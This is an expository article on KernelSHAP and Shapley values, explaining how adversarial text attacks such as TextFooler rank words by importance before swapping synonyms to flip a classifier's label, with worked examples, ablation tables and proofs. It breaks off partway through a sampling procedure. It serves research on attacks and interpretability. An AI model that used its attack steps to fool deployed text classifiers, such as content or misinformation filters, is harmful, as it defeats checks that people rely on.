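# KernelSHAP and the Ranking of Input Words in Text Attack Research

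## Ranking words by their effect on a prediction

KernelSHAP estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a machine learning model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as a way to explain the predictions of any model. It switches parts of the input on and off, records the output each time and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The regression coefficients estimate Shapley values, which are used in cooperative game theory to divide a group's joint earnings among its members.

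When the input is a sentence, KernelSHAP usually treats each word as a part and gives it a number. Such numbers are useful in research on adversarial text, which is text that someone has altered to make a model err. An attacker may want to change only a few words, but trying every combination takes too much computation. Many attacks therefore begin with a word ranking, which orders the words by their estimated effect on the prediction. The score used for the ranking is usually much simpler than KernelSHAP. The attack deletes one word, runs the model again, and measures how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. This score and the Shapley value can rank the same words in opposite orders, even in a three-word sentence.

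### Text classifiers and adversarial examples

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or sports and business for news items. It typically computes a probability for each class and chooses the most probable one. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of ways to explain language models, uses short review sentences as its running examples. One of them, "we never feel anything for these characters", gets a probability of 0.95 for its correct class, negative. In an invented attack, replacing "characters" with "people" lowers that probability to 0.03 without changing the meaning of the review.

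Security researchers call the altered sentence an adversarial example, and the model under attack the victim model. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) require the victim to label the altered text differently from the original, and the two texts to reach a minimum score on a similarity function. The similarity function is a stand-in for the requirement that the correct answer stay the same. Madsen and colleagues also make this distinction. If an edit changes both the correct answer and the model's label, the result is a counterfactual example, and the model has made no mistake.

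Automatic similarity measures don't always catch changes of meaning. Jin and colleagues give an example from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence "a kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running". If "kid" is replaced with "girl" in the first sentence, it no longer follows, so a model that changes its label is right. Jin and colleagues also had people label a mixture of original and altered texts. The labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases for film reviews and 85% for entailment. Some of the disagreement is probably annotator noise, but some of the alterations counted as successful attacks must have changed the meaning.

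### The two-step attack

Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, an attack that became a standard reference point. It first ranks the words and then replaces them in that order until the label changes. For word rankings, what matters is that ranking and replacement are separate steps.

In the ranking step, TextFooler scores every word of the original sentence and sorts the words from highest score to lowest. It drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. Starting with the top word, it looks up as many as 50 near neighbours in a set of word vectors tuned for synonyms, ignoring any whose cosine similarity is too low. It also discards candidates that have a different part of speech or make the whole sentence too different from the original. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and runs the victim model on the result. If any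 of them changes the predicted label, TextFooler keeps the one that leaves the sentence closest in meaning to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the probability of the correct class the most and moves to the next word.

TextFooler ranks the words once, from the original sentence, and does not revise the order as it replaces them, so a poor initial ranking is never corrected.

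One of the film reviews in the paper reads: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". These three word replacements flipped the label that the review received from a recurrent neural network Jin and colleagues had trained on film reviews.

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) divides attacks like this into four components: a goal, a set of permitted changes, a set of constraints, and a search method that decides which changes to try and when. Word ranking is part of the search method. Instead of ranking words, an attack can work through the text in reading order or pick words at random. It can also keep several partly altered versions going at once, which is called beam search,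 or generate new versions from old ones with a genetic algorithm. Roth and colleagues favor ranking because changing the influential words first keeps the total alteration small.

### What the attacker can observe

How an attacker scores a word depends on what they can learn about the victim model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, separates white-box attackers, who know everything about a system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about its insides. A black-box attacker may still be able to submit inputs and receive "labels or model confidences" in return. Which of the two they receive matters a great deal for ranking words, and the literature on text attacks divides black-box access accordingly. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) sorts attacks by whether they use full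 knowledge of the model, output probabilities or output labels, as does *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

An attacker with full knowledge of the model can compute gradients, which measure how quickly the loss (the model's error on the input) changes as the numbers representing each word change. A word's score is usually the length of the gradient vector at its position, and one backward pass through the network is enough to score every word in the sentence. HotFlip, a 2018 attack, also uses the gradient's direction to estimate the effect of a particular swap before making it.

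Even when gradients are available, choosing important words may not be as trivial as Jin and colleagues say. Roth and colleagues point out that the gradient is a reliable guide only if the loss is close to linear around the input and the other words stay fixed. They suspect that neither assumption holds in most cases, but add that gradient-based attacks usually find an adversarial example anyway.

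An attacker who receives only probabilities has to test how changes to the text affect them. The attacker can delete a word, or replace it with a token that should carry no information, such as the mask token used to train BERT-like models, and measure the change in probability. Each test requires one query, which is one run of the victim model on one version of the text. Liang and colleagues place TextFooler among the attacks with this level of access. KernelSHAP also needs only the model's outputs.

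In the hard-label setting, the victim model returns only its chosen class. Liang and colleagues describe this as the most restrictive and most realistic case. It makes words hard to rank because, when a model is confident about a sentence, deleting any one word often leaves the label unchanged, and every word then scores zero. LimeAttack, one of the attacks that Liang and colleagues compare, avoids this problem by using LIME, an explanation method older than KernelSHAP that also fits a simple linear model around one input. People with no hostile purpose can face the same restriction. *Label Forensics* (2025) concerns an outside investigator who can send sentences to somebody else's classifier and receives a class name for each one but no confidence score.

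### The deletion score and its ablation

For a victim that returns probabilities, TextFooler scores a word by removing it. Write $F_Y(X)$ for the probability that the victim gives to the correct class $Y$ on sentence $X$, and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ for the sentence without word $w_i$. If the label survives the deletion, the score is the fall in probability:

$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

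If the deletion alone flips the label to another class $\bar{Y}$, TextFooler adds the rise in that class's probability:

$$I_{w_i} = \bigl(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\bigr) + \bigl(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\bigr)$$

With only two classes, the extra term does not change the ranking. One class gains whatever probability the other loses, so the term doubles the score, but only for words whose deletion changes the predicted class, and those words already had the largest falls in that class's original probability. With three or more classes, the term can move a word up the list. The deletion score is the fall in the predicted class's probability, without the extra term.

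Ranking words by deletion takes few queries. A sentence of $n$ words needs $n + 1$, one for the intact sentence and one for each deletion. Jin and colleagues report an average of 166 queries for an attack on BERT, a pre-trained language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews of about 20 words. The ranking accounts for roughly 21 of those queries, and trial replacements account for the rest. For film reviews of about 215 words, an attack on a convolutional network took 524 queries on average, about two fifths of them for the ranking.

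Jin and colleagues tested whether the ranking justifies this computation by choosing which words to replace at random instead. They kept the replacement step and the share of words altered the same, and attacked BERT on three datasets: MR (single sentences from film reviews), AG (news items in four topics) and SNLI (textual entailment). They measured accuracy under attack, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

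| Dataset | Accuracy before attack (%) | After attack, ranked words (%) | After attack, random words (%) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0 | 11.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| AG | 94.2 | 12.5 | 80.8 | 68.3 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 59.2 | 55.2 |

The paper summarises this as an increase in after-attack accuracy of "more than 45%" on all three datasets. This must mean percentage points, because a relative increase of 45% would be far too low for MR, where accuracy rises to almost six times its former value. Even in percentage points, the phrase understates the result, since the smallest increase is 55.2.

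Replacing randomly chosen words lowers accuracy by 17.7 points on MR and 30.2 points on SNLI. But most of the attack's effect comes from choosing the right words to replace, at least when the number of words is fixed.

The ablation compares the ranking only with no ranking, so it gives no reason to prefer deletion scores to another sensible score. Jin and colleagues also do not say whether the random draw could select stop words such as "the" or "when". The paper's prose puts the stop-word filter in the ranking step, but its pseudocode puts it in the replacement step. If the draw could select stop words, part of the effect that the table attributes to the ranking would be due to the filter. The victim models date from 2019, and the ablation does not show how large the gap would be on a current large language model.

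Attack researchers still rank input words by importance. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes importance rankings based on the model's raw output scores as common in word-level attacks, and tries LIME instead. Roth and colleagues had earlier listed LIME and SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, among the scoring functions that attack researchers might adapt.

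### Coalitions and the Shapley value

A deletion score compares the full sentence with the same sentence minus one word, so it doesn't measure how the model behaves when several words are missing. Liang and colleagues make a related criticism of hard-label attacks that score each token separately. They argue that these attacks tend to pick out function words and miss groups of words that together anchor a prediction.

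The Shapley value takes the other combinations of words into account. A coalition is a subset of the input's words that is present while the rest are absent. A sentence of $n$ words has $2^n$ coalitions, including the empty one and the full sentence. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the words in coalition $S$ are present. In text attacks, that output is normally the probability of one class. Absent words can be deleted, replaced with a mask token, or handled another way, and the numbers depend on this choice.

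Adding word $i$ to a coalition $S$ changes the output by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the word's marginal contribution to that coalition. The deletion score is the marginal contribution when $S$ contains all the other words. The temporal head score, which Roth and colleagues list in their survey, is the marginal contribution when $S$ contains only the words before $i$. Neither choice of $S$ is obviously right.

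The Shapley value avoids choosing. It averages the marginal contribution over all coalitions that the word could join, with particular weights. In the notation above, the classic formula that Lundberg and Lee give is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $|S|$ is the number of words in $S$.

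The factorials in the Shapley formula count the orders in which the words of a sentence can be added one at a time, starting from none. There are $n!$ such orders, which determine only when each word switches from absent to present; each word keeps its place in the sentence. For a given coalition $S$, the words of $S$ can come before word $i$ in $|S|!$ orders, and the remaining words can follow it in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. The product of these two numbers, divided by $n!$, is the share of all orders in which exactly the words of $S$ come before word $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the word's average marginal contribution over all orders, weighted equally.

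Lundberg and Lee justify this average with a uniqueness result from game theory. They consider explanations that consist of a baseline plus one number per feature, and they require three properties. The baseline and the numbers must add up to the model's output. A feature that is missing from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, that feature's number must not fall. For a given value function, only the Shapley values satisfy all three properties.

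Deletion scores pass the test about changing models, because each deletion score is itself a marginal contribution. Where they fail is in adding up.

### The example "Superb moving debut"

Suppose a classifier labels reviews as positive or negative, and its input is the three-word review "Superb moving debut". The probabilities of "positive" below are made up, but they follow an ordinary pattern in which either "superb" or "moving" is enough for a positive prediction, and "debut" leans slightly positive.

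| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.30 |
| superb | 0.70 |
| moving | 0.70 |
| debut | 0.40 |
| superb, moving | 0.75 |
| superb, debut | 0.80 |
| moving, debut | 0.80 |
| superb, moving, debut | 0.85 |

The deletion scores use only the last four rows. Removing either "superb" or "moving" lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.80, so each word scores 0.05. Removing "debut" lowers it to 0.75, a score of 0.10. By this measure "debut" is the most important word in the review and twice as important as either word of praise, though few readers would agree.

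The Shapley values are based on how much each word changes the prediction when the words are added one at a time, in each of the six possible orders.

| Order of arrival | superb adds | moving adds | debut adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb, moving, debut | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| superb, debut, moving | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| moving, superb, debut | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| moving, debut, superb | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
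| debut, superb, moving | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| debut, moving, superb | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.225** | **0.225** | **0.10** |
| **Deletion score** | **0.05** | **0.05** | **0.10** |

The formula gives the same answer without listing the orders. "Superb" adds 0.40 to the empty coalition (weight 1/3), 0.05 to "moving" (weight 1/6), 0.40 to "debut" (weight 1/6), and 0.05 to "moving" and "debut" together (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is 0.225.

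Shapley values put "superb" and "moving" in a tie for first and "debut" last, while deletion scores reverse the order and put "debut" first. "Debut" adds 0.10 whichever other words are present, so both methods score it 0.10. "Superb" adds 0.40 if it comes before "moving" but only 0.05 if it comes after, because the effects of the two words largely overlap. A deletion score measures only what a word adds when all the others are already present, so the scores for "superb" and "moving" both leave out the effect they share.

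Removing both words of praise lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.40, a drop of 0.45, although their individual deletion scores add up to just 0.10. The Shapley values of all three words sum to 0.55, which is exactly the difference between the probability for the empty review, 0.30, and the full one, 0.85. The three deletion scores sum to 0.20, which leaves 0.35 of that difference not attributed to any word.

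Deletion scores tend to be too low for words that can substitute for each other and too high for words that depend on each other. Suppose two words have no effect individually but raise the probability by 0.40 when both are present. Deleting either one removes the whole effect, so each gets a deletion score of 0.40, and the total is twice the actual effect. Their Shapley values are 0.20 each.

In the hard-label setting, deleting one word at a time cannot rank the words in the same review. Let the value function be 1 when the label is "positive" and 0 when it is "negative", with the boundary at a probability of 0.5. Deleting any single word leaves the label at "positive", so all three deletion scores are zero. The Shapley values still separate the words, with 0.5 for "superb", 0.5 for "moving" and 0 for "debut", because they also use sparser coalitions, such as "debut" alone, where the label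 does change.

None of this settles which word an attacker should replace first, because the scores measure the effect of deleting words, not replacing them. Shapley values also take more computation than deletion scores. The example needed eight runs of the model for the Shapley values and four for the deletion scores. For a review of 20 words, the average length in Jin and colleagues' film-review data, deletion scores take 21 runs and exact Shapley values take 1,048,576. Anyone who wants Shapley values for real text therefore has to estimate them. KernelSHAP does this by recasting the average as a regression, which it can approximate from a sample of coalitions.

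## How a weighted linear regression yields Shapley values

KernelSHAP explains a prediction by building a second, much simpler model that imitates the victim model around one sentence. The simpler model is a baseline plus one number for each word that is present. Lundberg and Lee write this linear explanation model as

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

where $M$ is the number of words in the sentence (written $n$ in the formulas above) and $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Each coalition corresponds to one string of zeros and ones, so $g$ makes a prediction for every coalition. The baseline $\phi_0$ is its prediction when no words are present. Each coefficient $\phi_i$ is the amount that word $i$ adds, and this amount is the same whichever other words are there.

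Victim models rarely behave like this. In "Superb moving debut", for example, "superb" adds 0.40 without "moving" but only 0.05 with it. A linear explanation model assigns a single weight to "superb", so it can't match all of the victim model's outputs.

Lundberg and Lee found that six earlier explanation methods, including LIME, all produce models of this form but choose the coefficients differently. They argue for using the Shapley values as the coefficients, and support this choice with two theorems. One derives the values from properties that an explanation ought to have, and the other derives them from a regression.

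### The properties that single out Shapley values

The first theorem concerns the three properties from the previous section, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy ($\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i = v(N)$, with $\phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$), missingness (an absent feature gets zero) and consistency. Consistency means that if a word's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one model as in another, its coefficient must be at least as large too.

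Missingness has no effect when the features are the words of the sentence, because all of them are present in the original input. The Shapley values then follow from local accuracy and consistency.

Lundberg and Lee base their claim that only the Shapley values have all three properties on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young. Lloyd Shapley's original 1953 derivation used four axioms, which *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler et al., 2026) lists as efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Efficiency is the game-theory name for local accuracy. Young kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the other two with a single condition on marginal contributions, and this condition became Lundberg and Lee's consistency.

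Consistency implies that a word's coefficient depends only on that word's marginal contributions. Suppose a word's marginal contribution to each coalition is the same in two models. By consistency, its coefficient in the second model can't be lower than in the first, and its coefficient in the first can't be lower than in the second, so the two coefficients must be equal.

Lundberg and Lee left out symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable words get equal coefficients, because they believed that consistency implies it. Van Batenburg (2025) disproves this with a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. The counterexample is a rule that deletes the words one by one in a fixed order and credits each word with the resulting fall in output. The credits add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the rule is locally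 accurate. The rule is consistent because each credit is a marginal contribution to one particular coalition, but the credits are generally not Shapley values.

The temporal head score, already used in text attacks, is a score of this kind. It measures how much each word adds to the output when it joins the words before it, which amounts to deleting the words from last to first. In "Superb moving debut" it gives 0.40 to "superb", 0.05 to "moving" and 0.10 to "debut". These add up to 0.55, as local accuracy requires. But "superb" scores eight times as much as "moving" only because it comes first, since replacing one with the other in any coalition leaves the output unchanged.

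The theorem is therefore false as Lundberg and Lee state it, but adding symmetry as a condition fixes it. Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley values are the only coefficients with local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry, after restricting consistency and symmetry to features present in the input. He also corrects the formula printed in the theorem. In one of his examples, the printed formula gives coefficients that sum to 1 instead of 2. The classic Shapley formula, which Lundberg and Lee give elsewhere in their paper, does not have this error.

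### The Shapley kernel

The second theorem concerns a regression. Run the victim model on every coalition, then choose the coefficients of $g$ that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \pi(|S|)\,\bigl[v(S) - g(S)\bigr]^2$$

where $g(S)$ is the explanation model's prediction for coalition $S$. The weight $\pi$ depends only on how many words are present. Lundberg and Lee show that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if a coalition of $s$ out of $M$ words has the weight

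$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

and the regression has no penalty on the size or number of coefficients. These weights are the Shapley kernel. The numerator is the same for every coalition, so it has no effect on the solution, and Fumagalli and colleagues leave it out.

For a sentence of four words, the weights are:

| Words present | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
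|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The weight is highest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full and lowest for those with about half the words. The ratio between the highest and lowest weights grows quickly with sentence length. In a 20-word sentence, a single-word coalition has a weight of 1/20, which is 48,620 times the weight of a ten-word coalition. But there are 184,756 ten-word coalitions and only 20 single-word ones, so the ten-word coalitions have a total weight of 0.19, compared with 1 for the single-word ones.

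The kernel is symmetric, meaning that a coalition has the same weight as its complement, the set of words it leaves out. Swapping $s$ and $M-s$ doesn't change the formula's result, because there are as many ways to choose $s$ words to keep as $s$ words to drop. "Superb" alone therefore has the same weight as "moving debut".

For the empty coalition and the full sentence, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. Any error on either of them would make the whole sum infinite, so the solution has to match both outputs exactly. The two infinite weights therefore act as two equality constraints:

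$$\phi_0 = v(\emptyset), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$$

Together these constraints guarantee local accuracy. A program can enforce them without handling infinite weights by fixing the baseline at $v(\emptyset)$, expressing the last coefficient as the full coalition's value minus the baseline and the other coefficients, and fitting those other coefficients to the remaining $2^M - 2$ coalitions.

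Van Batenburg found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's proof. They replace the infinite weights with a finite number $c$, solve the regression and let $c$ grow, assuming without proving that the solutions approach the solution of the problem with infinite weights. Van Batenburg proves the theorem without this assumption by imposing the two constraints from the start.

### Fitting the three-word review

With three words, the kernel gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the six coalitions between the empty and full ones, so the problem becomes ordinary least squares with two constraints. The empty review has a probability of 0.30, so $\phi_0 = 0.30$. The full review has a probability of 0.85, so the three coefficients must sum to 0.55. "Superb" and "moving" are interchangeable, so they get the same coefficient, $a$, which leaves $0.55 - 2a$ for "debut".

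Substituting these into the six squared errors gives

$$2(0.40 - a)^2 + 2(2a - 0.45)^2 + 2(a - 0.05)^2$$

times the common weight of 1/3. The derivative is zero when $6a = 1.35$, so $a = 0.225$. The coefficients are 0.225 for "superb", 0.225 for "moving" and 0.10 for "debut", the same as the averages over the six orders of arrival.

The linear model with these coefficients is not a close imitation of the classifier:

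| Words present | Fitted probability | Error (actual minus fitted) |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.525 | 0.175 |
| moving | 0.525 | 0.175 |
| debut | 0.400 | 0 |
| superb, moving | 0.750 | 0 |
| superb, debut | 0.625 | 0.175 |
| moving, debut | 0.625 | 0.175 |

The regression underestimates the probability by 0.175 whenever exactly one of the two words of praise is present. So it can fit poorly even when the Shapley values are exactly correct.

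The errors come from the overlap between "superb" and "moving". One extra term for that pair is enough to reproduce all eight outputs:

$$v = 0.30 + 0.40\,z_{\text{superb}} + 0.40\,z_{\text{moving}} + 0.10\,z_{\text{debut}} - 0.35\,z_{\text{superb}}\,z_{\text{moving}}$$

In a formula like this, a word's Shapley value is its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of each joint term that contains it. Here that is 0.40 − 0.35/2, which is again 0.225. Fumagalli and colleagues describe a general result of this kind. When joint terms are added to the weighted regression, with the same weights and constraints, the fitted model still has the same Shapley values as the original value function.

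Their explanation is geometric. Least squares projects the list of outputs onto the set of models it can choose from. Projecting first onto a larger set that includes joint terms, and then onto the linear models within it, gives the same result as projecting directly onto the linear models.

### Why least squares returns an average

Lundberg and Lee's intuition is that a word's Shapley value is the weighted mean output for coalitions that contain the word minus the weighted mean output for coalitions that don't. For "superb", this is 0.775 − 0.55 = 0.225. Similarly, when least squares is fitted with a single on/off variable, the coefficient is the mean output when the variable is on minus the mean output when it is off. With many words, the kernel has to weight the coalitions so that the presence of other words doesn't distort the comparison.

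The proof can be short. Write $\Delta$ for $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the total that the coefficients must share out. At the minimum, moving a little credit from one word to another must not reduce the weighted squared error. This gives one condition for each word $i$:

$$\sum_{S \ni i,\; S \neq N} \pi(|S|)\,\bigl[v(S) - g(S)\bigr] = \nu$$

where $\nu$ is the same number for every word. In other words, the weighted errors over all the coalitions that contain a word must have the same total whichever word one picks. The table for the three-word review passes this test. The errors for coalitions containing "superb" add up to 0.35 before weighting, and so do those for "moving" and "debut".

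Solving these conditions together with the constraint on the sum gives a closed formula. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, derive it as

$$\phi = A^{-1}\left(b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}b - \Delta}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, $b_i$ is the sum of $\pi(|S|)\,[v(S) - v(\emptyset)]$ over the intermediate coalitions that contain word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is the total weight of those that contain both $i$ and $j$. Without the constraint on the sum, the solution would be $A^{-1}b$, and the fraction adjusts it so that the coefficients add up to $\Delta$. The victim model's outputs for intermediate coalitions appear only in $b$, while $A$ depends only on the kernel.

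When the regression includes every coalition, $A$ has a very simple form. All its diagonal entries are equal, and so are all the others. Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, call such weights regular and use this fact to obtain explicit solutions. For the Shapley kernel, the diagonal entries exceed the others by $(M-1)/M$, and the solution reduces to

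$$\phi_i = \frac{\Delta}{M} + \frac{M}{M-1}\,\bigl(b_i - \bar{b}\bigr)$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the average of the $b_i$. Every word starts with an equal share of the total, and the second term raises or lowers that share according to how high the outputs are when the word is present. In the example, the equal share is 0.183. The values of $b$ are 0.45 for each word of praise and 0.367 for "debut", so "superb" and "moving" each gain 0.042 and "debut" loses 0.083. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) separates the equal share in the same way, which turns the constrained regression into an unconstrained one.

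What remains is to show that this expression is an average of marginal contributions. Take an intermediate coalition $S$ of $s$ words and work out what $v(S)$ is multiplied by in the formula for $\phi_i$. The output $v(S)$ counts towards $b$ for each of the $s$ words in $S$, so its share in the average $\bar{b}$ is $s/M$. If $S$ contains word $i$, the multiplier is

$$\frac{M}{M-1}\,\pi(s)\left(1 - \frac{s}{M}\right) = \frac{(s-1)!\,(M-s)!}{M!}$$

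If $S$ does not contain $i$, the multiplier is

$$-\frac{M}{M-1}\,\pi(s)\,\frac{s}{M} = -\frac{s!\,(M-s-1)!}{M!}$$

These are the weights in the Shapley formula. Each coalition $S$ that lacks word $i$ pairs with the coalition $S \cup \{i\}$. Their multipliers have the same size and opposite signs, so together they give the Shapley weight times $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. The equal share $\Delta/M$ supplies the two missing outputs, $v(N)$ with a multiplier of $1/M$ and $v(\emptyset)$ with $-1/M$. The copies of $v(\emptyset)$ subtracted inside $b$ cancel.

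A coalition and its complement also have multipliers of equal size and opposite sign, so raising $v$ by the same amount for both leaves every Shapley value unchanged. Fumagalli and colleagues state the general result that Shapley values depend only on the differences between $v(S)$ and the output for the complement of $S$. In the three-word example, the error for "superb" equals the error for "moving, debut", so the two cancel.

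### The earlier result in game theory

The regression theorem is almost thirty years older than KernelSHAP. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge in a footnote that, while writing their paper, they found an equivalent formulation in *Extremal Principle Solutions of Games in Characteristic Function Form* (Charnes, Golany and colleagues, 1988). Fumagalli and colleagues credit the theorem to Charnes and his co-authors. Lundberg and Lee's contribution was to apply it to the predictions of machine learning models and to connect it with LIME.

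In a cooperative game, a coalition of players may earn more or less than its members would separately. Charnes and colleagues studied how to approximate such a game by an additive one, in which each player contributes a fixed amount. Faigle and Grabisch report that Charnes and colleagues solved this problem for any positive weights that depend only on coalition size, and obtained the Shapley value as a special case.

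The coefficients of a linear fit are Shapley values only under suitable weights and constraints. If all coalitions have equal weight and the constraint on the sum is dropped, the coefficients are instead the Banzhaf values, which average a player's marginal contributions equally over all coalitions. Faigle and Grabisch attribute this result to Hammer and Holzman.

The weight formula printed in Faigle and Grabisch appears to be inverted. The Shapley kernel can also be written as $1/\bigl(M\binom{M-2}{s-1}\bigr)$, but Faigle and Grabisch give $\binom{M-2}{s-1}$ as the weight. With four words, that would make a two-word coalition count twice as much as a one-word coalition instead of half as much, and the solution would no longer be the Shapley values.

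### How LIME's regression differs

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* to help people judge whether to trust a classifier. One of their example classifiers separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

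LIME also removes words, records the outputs and fits a linear model by least squares. It minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $f(z)$ is the victim model's output for the altered text $z$. The squared-error loss is the same as in KernelSHAP. The differences are in the weights $\pi_x$ and in the penalty $\Omega$.

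LIME's weights fall as the altered text becomes less similar to the original $x$. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for $D$, and the width $\sigma$ determines how fast the weights fall. A text with one word missing gets a large weight and a text with one word left gets a very small one, whereas the Shapley kernel weights the two equally. LIME's weights suit its purpose of describing how the model behaves near the original input, but the method has no rule for choosing $\sigma$, and the choice can change a word ranking.

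The three-word review shows how much the kernel width affects LIME's weights. Suppose LIME's regression has a baseline and no limit on the number of words, and uses every coalition except the empty one, for which cosine distance is undefined. With a width of 0.25, the full review has a weight of 1, each two-word coalition about 0.58 and each single word about 0.06. With a very large width, all seven weights are nearly equal.

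| Regression | superb | moving | debut | Fitted probability for the full review (actual 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley kernel | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.850 |
| LIME weights, width 0.25 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.107 | 0.863 |
| LIME weights, very large width | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.056 | 0.894 |

With the narrow width, LIME ranks "debut" first, as the deletion score does, and for a similar reason. The regression mostly compares the full review with versions that lack one word. With the very large width, "superb" and "moving" rank highest again.

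The penalty $\Omega$ limits the explanation to $K$ words, because Ribeiro and colleagues wanted it to be short enough for a person to read. LIME first selects $K$ words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by least squares. An attacker cannot use the result to rank the remaining words, because their coefficients are all zero. Setting $K$ to the number of words in the sentence avoids this.

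KernelSHAP's guarantee holds only when the regression has no penalty. Covert and Lee note that the public SHAP software nevertheless allows one, and Lundberg and Lee used a version of the lasso when they compared KernelSHAP with LIME. A penalty may make estimates from a small sample more stable, but if it remains when the regression covers every coalition, the coefficients may not be the Shapley values.

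Lundberg and Lee say that LIME violates local accuracy, consistency or both. The last column of the table shows that neither version of LIME satisfies local accuracy, because its regression has no constraint that forces the scores to reproduce the probability of the prediction being explained. An attacker who only wants to know which word to try first may not care whether the scores add up. For that attacker, LIME's bigger drawback is that the ranking can depend on an arbitrary width.

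In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that when two explanations of one prediction disagree, asking which is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. The theorems can't settle that preference, so Lundberg and Lee compared the methods with how people assign credit.

### Comparison with human judgments

In one study, 30 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, considered a sickness score that depends on two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 5 if a patient has only one symptom, 2 if both, and 0 if neither. They had to divide the score of a patient with both symptoms between the fever and the cough. The Shapley value of each symptom is 1, the average of the change in score when it comes first (+5) and when it comes second (−3). The deletion score would be −3 for each, because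 removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5.

In the other study, 52 people read a story about three men who answered a set of questions and together earned money according to the best score among them. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Deletion scores would give the first man $1, because the group would have earned $4 without him, and would give the other two nothing.

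Lundberg and Lee report that the human answers agreed much more strongly with the Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an explanation method for neural networks. This is some evidence that the properties behind Shapley values match how people think credit should be shared, at least in small problems whose rules they know. Each comparison uses only the most common human answer, which weakens this evidence because it hides how many participants disagreed.

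The studies also assume, as Lundberg and Lee state openly, that a good explanation should agree with one given by a person who understands the model. That is reasonable for explaining a prediction to people, but less obviously so for changing the prediction. Neither study used a text classifier or altered an input to see whether the highest-scoring part was the one that changed the output.

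## Estimating the scores from a limited number of queries

KernelSHAP can fit its regression to a random sample of coalitions, so the user can choose how many queries to make. For a 20-word sentence, that number can be anywhere between the 21 needed for deletion scores and the 1,048,576 needed for exact Shapley values. Because the sample is random, two runs on the same sentence give somewhat different scores, and sometimes a different word ranking.

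### Drawing the coalitions

For a sentence of $M$ words, the sampling version that Covert and Lee analyse works as follows:

1. Query the victim model on the full sentence and on the empty one. These outputs fix the baseline and the sum of the coefficients.
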